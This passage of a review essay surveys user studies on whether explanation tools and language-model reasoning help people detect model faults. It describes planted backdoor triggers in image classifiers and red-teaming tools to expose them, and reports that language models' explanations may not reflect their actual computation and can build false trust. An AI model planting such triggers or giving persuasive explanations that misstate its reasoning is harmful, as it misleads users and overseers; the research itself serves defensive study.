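| Duplicate categories | Used three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
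| Outdated data | Asked if a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model from 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

The problem with age was visible in a plot. Only high earners had their ages changed to 38, so the model learned that people of exactly that age tend to earn a lot, and the plot for age had a sharp spike at 38. One participant saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

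A data scientist could answer the last two questions in the table from general experience. On the other four, participants succeeded in only 11 of 44 attempts, even though the researchers asked about each affected feature by name and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

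### Misread plots

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data, models and tools, and asked what the axes of each plot stood for. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on the plots that explained a single prediction, and 1.9% could for the other two kinds of plot. About half did not understand the scores at all. Many mistook them for the model's predictions or for the true incomes in the data.

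The scores measure how much a feature changes the prediction, on the logarithmic scale of the formula above. A score of +1 multiplies the odds of a high income by about 2.7, which would raise a 25% chance to about 48%. Someone who reads the score as a probability would badly misjudge the feature's effect.

The researchers showed half of the participants plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable (p<0.001). But they were not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion about the data or the model, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the other participants did. About two thirds of all participants rated it favourably for deployment.

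Participants read the additive model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots, and with less mental effort. More experienced participants read the plots better and were more reluctant to deploy the model, though Kaur and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

Everyone in these studies had an interpretability tool, so the results can't show whether people would have done better without one. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison in a pre-registered experiment with 119 practitioners. One group explored the data and model in an ordinary programming notebook. Others also had plots from an additive model or SHAP, or an interactive tool from Microsoft or Google.

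People with the plots spent a fifth as much time on the task as people without tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. People who used the interactive tools, which the researchers had hoped would make them think harder, also gave inaccurate answers and found that the work took more effort.

The researchers think that people stop at the first answer that seems good enough. In their example, a model predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and the question is what would change its prediction for a 37-year-old passenger from survival to death. Raising the age to 70 would not change the prediction, because the passenger travelled first class, but it sounds right because older passengers were less likely to survive. Someone who sees a plot of survival against age can easily reach this wrong answer, while someone without the plot has to investigate further.

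### An explanation that contained the answer

In the fraud study, Martin and colleagues used a second model to check whether the explanations contained anything useful. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) instead made an artificial explanation they knew to be informative.

The researchers recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning for two tasks. In the model-selection task, participants compared two image classifiers meant to detect buses and trains. The researchers had trained one correctly and the other on photographs of cars, vans and trucks wrongly labelled as buses or trains. Participants studied 32 example images with both models' predictions, then judged which model was more likely to be right on each of 12 new images. They also answered three questions about which model to deploy at a station.

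In the other task, participants saw an image, the correctly trained model's prediction and a copy of the image with a large blurred rectangle, and said whether the blur would change the prediction.

One group saw no explanations. The others saw saliency maps from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or the artificial "oracle". SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel and averages the result over many noisy copies of the image. Some groups saw the maps only with the examples, while others also saw them with the test questions.

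For model selection, the oracle followed simple rules. If a model detected a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle, or an arbitrary rectangle if there was no vehicle. If the model detected neither, its map highlighted some other object. When both models gave the same answer, their maps highlighted the same object, more brightly for the more confident model. Suppose an image shows a car but no bus or train, and only the bad model detects one. Its map highlights the car and the good model's map highlights another object, such as a tree, so anyone who has worked out the rules can tell that the good model is right.

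| Explanation | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly. The researchers set a strict threshold of p=0.0083 because they made six comparisons on each task. The result closest to that threshold was a drop in accuracy for SmoothGrad with the test questions (p=0.010).

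Each group had about six people, so the 95% margins on these averages are around ten points either way, and the experiment could have missed a sizeable benefit from the oracle. The oracle's results are still informative, because people who had its maps averaged only 75.6% on model selection even though the maps contained the answer to every question about a new image.

If people can't find the answer in a map built to contain it, making Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad more faithful to the model would not be enough. People would also need to know how to read the map. Participants had to work out the oracle's rules themselves, and their accounts varied widely. One thought a model was looking for "long horizontal smears". A sentence stating the rules might have raised their scores a lot, and would be easier to provide than a better attribution method.

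Im and colleagues also report that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately, but only the oracle did so, and only on model selection. On that task, 41.7% of people who saw the oracle mentioned that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 16.7% of people who saw no maps. On the blur task, blurring never produced a detection where there had been none, and the maps seem to have distracted people from this simple pattern. Five of the six people without maps described it, but only 12.5% of those with Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad did.

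The experiment covered mislabelled training images but not spurious cues. Other researchers have planted spurious cues in image classifiers and then asked people whether the model was fit for release.

### Edits that can be scored

In the model-selection task, the person's judgement was final, so anyone who misread a map chose the wrong model. A developer who edits a model, by contrast, can measure its performance before and after each edit and keep only the edits that help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) accordingly treats debugging as a choice of repaired model, and scores that choice by the model's accuracy on test data.

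The test data have to resemble the cases the model will be used on. On held-out messages from the discussion groups, the cleaned religion classifier scored 5.4 points worse than the original, so a developer who had only those messages would have undone the repair. With labelled web pages, she could have chosen between the two classifiers without explanations, though explanations could still have helped her work out what to change.

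Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, tested this with neural networks that classify text. Each network computed 30 internal features from a document and combined them to choose a label. For every feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most strongly. Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the label it fitted, or said that it could fit either. If the majority disagreed with how the network used the feature, the researchers switched it off:

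$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}\big((\mathbf{W} \odot \mathbf{Q})\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ holds the 30 feature values, $\mathbf{W}$ the weights that connect them to the labels, $\mathbf{b}$ a constant for each label, and $\mathbf{p}$ the resulting probabilities. $\mathbf{Q}$ starts as a grid of ones and multiplies the weights entry by entry. Setting a feature's column in $\mathbf{Q}$ to zero removes that feature's influence. The researchers then retrained the final layer on the original data.

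The first experiment tested whether people could judge features from word clouds. On restaurant reviews, switching off the ten features that people rated highest harmed the network substantially, while switching off the ten they rated lowest slightly improved it. On product reviews, even the lowest-rated features were slightly useful.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then used the same religious messages and web pages as Ribeiro and colleagues. Based on workers' answers, they switched off about 14 of the 30 features, many of which responded to the names of people who had posted in the groups. They scored the networks with macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averages over the two labels and has a maximum of 1. After this change, the score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. They did not try switching off 14 random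 features, so part of the gain could have come from simplifying the network.

In another task, the networks classified people as surgeons or nurses from their biographies, and often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. Workers' edits reduced the gap between the sexes in both kinds of error, by about a third for one and more than half for the other. But when the researchers repeated the procedure with networks that detect abusive language, the edits increased gender bias.

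Many features in those networks responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and workers had left these features on because they fitted the "abusive" label. One person then switched off every feature that involved gendered words, which reduced most of the bias but also lowered performance somewhat. The researchers had to measure the bias to find out that the workers' edits had made it worse, because nobody could have seen this from the word clouds alone.

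### Recent work on developers

Several recent studies survey developers' opinions of explanations but do not measure whether their models improve. In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025), 89% of practitioners agreed that a tool for explaining code-writing models could be useful for fine-tuning them. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) examined how usable and satisfying ten novices and ten experts found an explanation tool. In *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), Weber surveyed software developers and found that they need more help understanding AI systems but that existing explanation tools fall short.

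In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) evaluated concept bottleneck models after repair. These models first score an image for concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "beach", and then predict a label from those scores. Six people reviewed the models' concepts and marked the ones that seemed spurious.

One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in a dataset where the background is a spurious cue. Enouen and Galhotra report each model's accuracy on its worst group of images, which falls when the model relies on the background. They tested one model that used patches of training images as concepts and another that used words.

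| Version of the model | Patches as concepts | Words as concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Marked concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Removed, then targeted retraining | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removing the marked concepts helped the first model a little but badly damaged the second. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the second model had only 10 to 30 concepts and relied so heavily on the background that little else remained after the removal. After ordinary retraining on the same biased images, new background concepts, such as "bamboo", replaced the old ones.

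Their targeted method gives more weight to training images that break the spurious pattern, such as a waterbird on grass. It also blends unwanted backgrounds into images that fit the pattern, so the background no longer predicts the label. Both models improved on average, although the word-based model's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points after targeted retraining. People had correctly identified many of the spurious concepts, and whether that helped depended on how the researchers used the information.

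The marking may not require a person. When a language model judged the word concepts instead, targeted retraining brought accuracy on the worst group to 58.3%, compared with 51.9% when people judged them. On a second image dataset, the figures were 87.5% with the language model and 89.3% with people. Readable concepts were useful for repairing these models, but a language model judged them about as well as the six participants did.

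## Can people find a defective image classifier from its explanations?

Enouen and Galhotra's reviewers knew that they were looking for spurious concepts, but a developer may not know whether a model has a defect. Researchers can't easily test whether explanations would help her find out, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's defects. A strange heat map might come from a fault in the model or from the explanation method itself.

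Researchers get around this by deliberately building a model with a known fault, explaining its predictions, and checking whether people can find the fault from the explanations. They also need a sound model for comparison, because otherwise someone who rejects every model would get a perfect score. The husky-and-wolf experiment was an early version without that comparison. Researchers now plant behaviours in language models in a similar way.

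### Four kinds of defect

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four defects in image classifiers and compared the resulting saliency maps by computer before involving any people.

| Defect | How the researchers planted it | What happened to the saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo | They highlighted the background |
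| Mislabelled training data | Swapped the labels of 10% of the bird and dog images | A mislabelled image's map looked much as it did with the correct label |
| Re-initialised weights | Replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output | With several methods, they hardly changed |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Gave pictures of clothes to models trained on digits, animals or everyday photographs | Some looked like the maps of a model trained on clothes |

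The model with the spurious backgrounds had clearly learned them, since it told sky from bamboo 97% of the time in pictures with no animal. Adebayo and colleagues compared its attribution maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the background, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Of 15 attribution methods, 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a looser ideal that took account of how each method highlighted an image of the background alone.

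For mislabelled images, the saliency maps from a model trained on the right label and one trained on the wrong label had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99. This is not very surprising, because a saliency map shows where the evidence for a label is, and a model that has learned to label a particular dog as a bird may still base that label on the part of the image showing the dog.

The result for re-initialised weights is more damaging to the methods it concerns, such as guided backpropagation. These methods trace the output back to the pixels with a modified calculation that favours positive contributions. Their maps looked almost the same after the learned weights in the network's later layers were replaced with random ones, so such a map can't reveal a fault in those layers.

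For the pictures of clothes, the maps could look alike even though most methods ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders. A person who only looks at the maps could therefore miss a difference that a computer would find.

Other kinds of explanation may work better for some of these defects. In a preliminary test, the researchers ranked training images by their influence on the model. They still had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find a mislabelled image.

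### People looked at the labels

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

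Participants judged a sound model and models with each kind of defect. The researchers randomised all the training labels, which made the label defect much more severe than in the computer tests. To create the spurious cue, they gave each of ten dog breeds its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. The maps came from SmoothGrad, the gradient method and integrated gradients. The gradient method measures each pixel's influence without SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up this influence as the image fades in from black.

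People rejected the model with random labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2. They also rejected the model with a re-initialised layer and the one that received unfamiliar breeds. Their main reason in all three cases was that the predicted labels were wrong. Anyone who recognises a beagle can tell without a map that the label "pug" is wrong, so these cases provide little evidence about whether maps help when the labels look right.

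The spurious backgrounds are more informative. The test images had the same backgrounds as the training images, so the labels were presumably mostly right.

| Average rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Model with spurious backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models using the maps. That seems too strong for the gradient method and SmoothGrad, where participants rated the defective model at least a point and a half lower than the sound one. Most participants also said that the defective model's maps did not highlight what they expected. Some participants still recommended the model, and participants shown integrated gradients maps rated it slightly higher than the sound one.

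However, no group saw the predictions without maps. Participants could have noticed for themselves that every Great Pyrenees was standing in snow, so we don't know how much of the fall in ratings the maps caused. The researchers also caution that people may rely less on labels when they know little about the subject.

### A cue nobody has thought of

A tester who sees a dog in snow can easily wonder whether the classifier relies on the snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user has no such suspicion. In their example, an engineer has to check a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a tag that one hospital adds to its images.

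They planted three cues in classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dogs: a text tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, which the model sorted by the patient's stage of development, the cue went with the pre-puberty class. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes and measured how often the prediction changed to the cue's class $j$:

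$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. The researchers then compared saliency maps from four attribution methods. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged X-ray, and an ideal map highlighting only the tag | 0.65–0.81 |
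| Sound model's map of a tagged X-ray, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of an X-ray without the tag | 0.35–0.75 |

An engineer who suspects the tag can pick tagged X-rays and check whether the maps for the pre-puberty class highlight it. But she could still be misled, because the maps also partly highlighted the tag when the model didn't rely on it. On the dog images, the gradient method's maps were closer to the ideal for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). The blur was hard to find even for someone looking for it, because the maps' similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35.

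An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at an image that has one. Suppose 2% of the X-rays are tagged and she inspects 20 at random. The chance that none has a tag is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. The map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag, so it could alert her only by looking odd in some other way.

The two models' maps of untagged X-rays did differ. For three of the four methods, the maps had similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak. But an engineer with one model has no sound version to compare it with, and even if she had one, a difference in the maps wouldn't lead her to look for a tag.

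Two other kinds of explanation have the same limitation. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", but the user has to name the concept and collect example images of it. If she tests only the finger joints and the wrist, she won't learn about the tag. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. For a tagged X-ray, these are other tagged X-rays, but the user has to start from a tagged X-ray and notice what the images have in common.

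This would explain why explanation methods look so much better in demonstrations than in tests with users. The person giving the demonstration usually knows what the fault is and which images will show it.

### Warned and unwarned testers

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether knowing about possible cues matters in practice. They had 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rate dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. They told one group about potential spurious cues but not the other. This time, some participants saw only the predictions.

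| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and the warning rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations were effective without a warning.

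Explanations may have helped a little even without a warning. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median rating of the faulty model was one point below that of the sound one whether or not people had been warned, while people who saw only predictions did not rate it lower. The warning also lowered the TCAV group's median rating of the sound model by a point, so it may have made that group more suspicious in general. Still, a median of 3 means the typical unwarned tester was undecided about a model that a planted cue could fool at least 85% of the time.

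*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that unknown cues may be detectable from some explanations after all, and proposes a way to measure how detectable they are from any type of explanation. But people can miss evidence of a fault even when an explanation contains it, as they did with the oracle maps in the study by Im and colleagues.

Listing what the model uses may be a more promising approach, because the user then doesn't have to guess. Concept bottleneck models do this, but the list only helps if it includes the cue under a name that people recognise.

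### Explanations against a page of examples

Asking people whether they would release a model is an imperfect test of whether they noticed its fault. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked participants directly which attributes of an image the model used.

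The study used two invented animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. When the legs were in an ambiguous position, Peekies were more likely to be blue and Stretchies red. Peekies also tended to have squarer blocks. The model learned to use legs, colour and block shape, and largely ignored the background and the animal's posture. Like the aliens in the study by Lage and colleagues, the animals were unfamiliar to everyone.

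The comparison group saw 50 images in five columns, sorted from very confident Peeky predictions to very confident Stretchy predictions. This display required no interpretability method. A second group saw concepts that an algorithm had found inside the model, each illustrated by images with the relevant region highlighted.

A third group saw counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered to change the prediction. The network was reversible, so the researchers could turn an image $x$ into internal features $\varphi(x)$, shift them towards one animal, and turn the result back into an image:

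$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\big)$$

Here $w$ holds the classifier's feature weights, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. As $\alpha$ grows, a viewer might see the legs move outwards and the body turn from blue to red.

Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people with academic degrees, trained them with three videos, and paid a bonus for each right answer. They analysed the answers of 192, after excluding people who had misunderstood the task or made little effort.

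| Correctly judged as relevant or irrelevant | Example images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than example images overall (p=0.441), though they helped people find the colour bias (p=0.033). Many people who saw the example images assumed that every Peeky would be blue if colour mattered, so they dismissed colour when they saw exceptions. A counterfactual avoids this problem by showing a single animal's colour change along with the prediction.

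But the counterfactuals also changed the background very slightly, and 12 people wrongly concluded from this that the model used the background. One inaccurate detail in an otherwise good explanation can therefore make people suspect a defect that the model doesn't have.

People shown concepts did worse than chance. A highlighted region can't distinguish a block's colour from its shape, because both are in the same place. Saliency maps have the same limitation.

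Since the questions named all five attributes, even this experiment did not test whether people could find a cue they hadn't thought of. But it shows that a developer may learn almost as much from well-arranged examples as from a sophisticated method. Such studies should therefore give people in the prediction-only condition plenty of predictions in a useful order.

### Guessing the wrong label

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) studied mistakes that a classifier made without any tampering. They told crowd workers what an image really showed and asked which wrong label the classifier had given it. Workers chose between that label and four random ones. Some also saw five saliency maps from three methods. Someone who understands why a classifier made a mistake should be better at guessing the wrong label it gave.

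The maps made people worse at this. In one experiment, workers guessed correctly 73% of the time with maps and 81% without. Those two conditions used different images, and most workers took part in both, so Shen and Huang ran a stricter experiment that used the same 200 images in both conditions and different workers in each. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without (p<0.01).

The maps lowered people's accuracy mainly on two types of error. When the classifier had confused things that look alike, accuracy fell from 84% to 66%. When it had apparently relied on the surroundings, for instance by seeing a bathroom and answering "shower curtain", accuracy fell from 59% to 41%. Help from a map would be most valuable for this second type, although it included only 18 images. The maps made no significant difference when the classifier had looked at only part of an object or had labelled a different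 object in the picture.

Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may have been inaccurate or in a format that people find hard to use. The task may also have favoured people without maps. The four alternative labels were random, so a worker could often pick the label that best suited the whole picture, but three of the maps blacked out at least half of it. The result is good evidence that these maps did not help lay people predict errors, but weaker evidence about whether they would help a developer who studies one map at a time.

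### Making the model reveal its trigger

All these explanations start from existing images. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested tools that create new images to make the classifier give a chosen output. These tools could in principle expose a cue that appears in none of the developer's data.

Researchers planted 12 triggers, or trojans, in a classifier with 1,000 labels. For one, they pasted a smiley emoji onto a few training images and labelled them "bullfrog", so the model learned to answer "bullfrog" whenever it saw the emoji. Four triggers were small patches like this. Four were visual styles, such as giving the whole image the texture of elephant skin. The other four were ordinary objects already in the photographs, including a fork that made the model answer "cicada".

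The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to highlight the trigger better than a simple edge detector, even though the test didn't require finding an image that contained it.

They then tested nine synthesis tools. One of the better ones adjusts the internal values of a realistic image generator until pasting the generated patch into other pictures makes the classifier give a chosen label. A variant called SNAFUE then searches a collection of natural images for ones that the classifier represents similarly to the patch, and keeps those that fool the classifier best. This produces photographs of real objects, which are easier to recognise than synthetic patches.

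For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Another 100 saw the images from all nine tools, for a total of 1,000 participants. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Four tools did best on average: the patch generator, a version of it that produces many patches at once, SNAFUE, and one method of visualising the model's output. There was no convincing evidence that three others worked. Even the best single tools led people to the right trigger no more than half the time, and none worked for the visual styles. People who saw the images from all nine tools did best overall, though not by a statistically significant margin. Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools together, because it was hard to predict which one would reveal a given trigger.

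This is better evidence for interpretability tools than the ratings of dog classifiers, because people had to identify the fault and could not get the answer from the model's labels. But the researchers made the task much easier by always including the right answer among the eight options and by aiming each tool at the label that the trigger produced. A developer who didn't know that "bullfrog" was affected would have to search all 1,000 labels and then decide which of the strange images pointed to a real fault.

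Casper and colleagues add that models tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) also warns that results from current tests may not carry over to real debugging. It proposes improving the tests with a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models.

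## Do language models' explanations help readers catch their mistakes?

In the image experiments, people had to work out what a highlighted patch or a strange synthetic picture meant. A language model's explanation is easier to read because it is in ordinary prose, and many chatbots show some of their reasoning without being asked. But an explanation can be easy to follow and still support a wrong answer.

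### A fluent case for any answer

LIME's scores are measurements of a model's behaviour, but a language model's explanation need not reflect the computation that produced its answer. If a user says she thinks the answer is B, the model may choose B because of that remark and then write an argument that mentions only the question. Even if every sentence of the argument is true, the reader doesn't learn why the model chose B.

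If a model's explanations describe how it decides, they should help people predict its other answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this with 28 people, who guessed how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without its explanations and 63.4% with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

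An explanation can help a reader check an answer even if it misdescribes how the model reached it. For example, a valid proof shows that a theorem is true, however the model produced the proof. Catching mistakes therefore depends more on whether readers can tell good arguments from bad ones than on whether the explanation matches the model's computation. Bansal and colleagues had to write their arguments for wrong answers by hand, but a language model can write an argument for almost any answer in seconds.

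*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers respond to flawed reasoning. Each of 68 people asked a model six factual questions and decided whether to accept its answers. In one example, the model correctly answered that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The sound version of its reasoning placed Miami in Florida, while the flawed version began by placing it in California. The researchers also varied whether the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing confidence, one expressing doubt, or neither.

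In one experiment, people accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning, so some of them noticed the flaws. But they accepted 96% of answers when the model sounded confident and 84% when it sounded doubtful. The researchers assigned the sentences expressing confidence or doubt without regard to the quality of the reasoning, yet these sentences affected people's decisions at least as much as the factual errors in the reasoning did. The experiment varied the reasoning but not the answers, so it doesn't show how often people catch wrong answers.

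Si and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier study of fact-checking and stated the result in their title, *Large language models help humans verify truthfulness except when they are convincingly wrong*. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite a later experiment by Kim and colleagues with a similar result. Explanations made people rely more on a model's answers to general-knowledge questions, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers, as did inconsistencies within the explanation.

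### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

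The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only.** Participants saw the problem and R1's answer.
- **Reasoning trace.** They also saw everything R1 had written before answering.
- **Summary.** They saw a shortened version of the trace, similar to what commercial chatbots show.
- **Argument for.** They saw an argument that the answer was right, which a different model had written afterwards.
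- **Arguments for and against.** They saw reasons to believe the answer and reasons to doubt it, also written afterwards.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 49.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 42.0% | 43.9% |
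| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. People who saw full traces accepted many more right answers than the answer-only group and rejected about the same share of wrong ones. Overall accuracy with full traces was 60.4%, the same as with arguments for and against.

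The last column of the table is what Palod and colleagues call false trust. Because half of the answers were right, it comes to

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{W}{R + W}$$

where $R$ is the share of right answers that people accept and $W$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. For the reasoning trace, this is 54.0 / (75.0 + 54.0), or 41.9%. Palod and colleagues write that traces and after-the-fact explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but by their own measure every kind of explanation reduced it. The one-sided argument did make people accept more wrong answers, 58.0% compared with 54.2%. False trust still fell because it made them accept even more right ones.

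Showing people arguments for and against a model's answer helped them choose which answers to accept, without making them more trusting overall. People accepted 57.3% of answers whether they saw the arguments or only the answer, but more of the accepted answers were right when they saw the arguments. If the arguments had only made people more trusting or more suspicious, the acceptance rate would have changed.

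However, all of these differences could be small or zero. Each acceptance or rejection rate is based on about 100 judgements, so the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 14 percentage points either way, and wider if one person's judgements tend to be alike. The best group rejected only 7.3 points more of the wrong answers than the answer-only group. Every group rejected about half of the wrong answers, roughly what they would have rejected by tossing a coin.

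Participants' ratings are a poor guide to which format to use. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model wrote the argument after R1 had answered, so it couldn't have been a record of R1's reasoning. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). People may call a trace helpful because they already believe the answer, so these figures don't show that clearer traces cause more mistakes.

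Two-sided arguments may also suit some readers better than others. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Those who said they might solve it with more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly with arguments for and against, compared with 47.4% with the answer alone. Those who said they knew the solution judged 61.5% correctly with the arguments, compared with 80.0% with the answer alone. These subgroups are small, but an argument against a right answer could plausibly make readers doubt an answer they would otherwise have recognised as right.

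### Full traces, summaries and overconfidence

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger, pre-registered experiment with 559 participants. Each solved ten reasoning problems of the kind used in law-school admission tests, with a chatbot beside the questions. Participants had to consult the chatbot at least once per problem but could ask it as much as they liked.

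One group saw only the chatbot's answers. A second saw a full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer. A third saw a summary of the reasoning and the answer together. The researchers chose problems on which the models they used gave the same answers, five right and five wrong.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
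| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

Summaries did not significantly change how many problems people solved (p=0.639). The 95% confidence interval for their effect, calculated from the averages and spreads, is about −0.4 to +0.2 problems, so a substantial benefit is unlikely. People with full traces solved fewer problems than either other group (p<0.001 for both).

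The full traces may not have caused that drop. They came from gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose reasoning is visible, while GPT-5 produced the answers and summaries in the other two conditions. The two models were equally accurate on these problems, but one may have made its mistakes sound more convincing. The button was another difference, though Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped, because it gave people a chance to think before they saw the answer. Only the comparison between summaries and answers alone has neither of these differences.

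The averages also don't show whether people with full traces accepted more wrong answers or rejected more right ones. But they do give a minimum for how many wrong answers people corrected, if the chatbot repeated the answers it had given when the researchers chose the problems. Someone who copied all of those answers would score 5, so people with the answer alone, who averaged 6.18, corrected at least 1.18 of the five wrong answers, or 24%. People with full traces corrected at least 0.46, or 9%. The true rates would be higher if people also rejected some right answers.

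People overestimated how many problems they had solved in every condition, even though the researchers had promised a bonus for a correct estimate. All three groups estimated about eight. People who saw full traces solved fewer problems than people who saw only answers, so their overestimate was significantly larger (p=0.003). Summaries didn't significantly change the overestimate.

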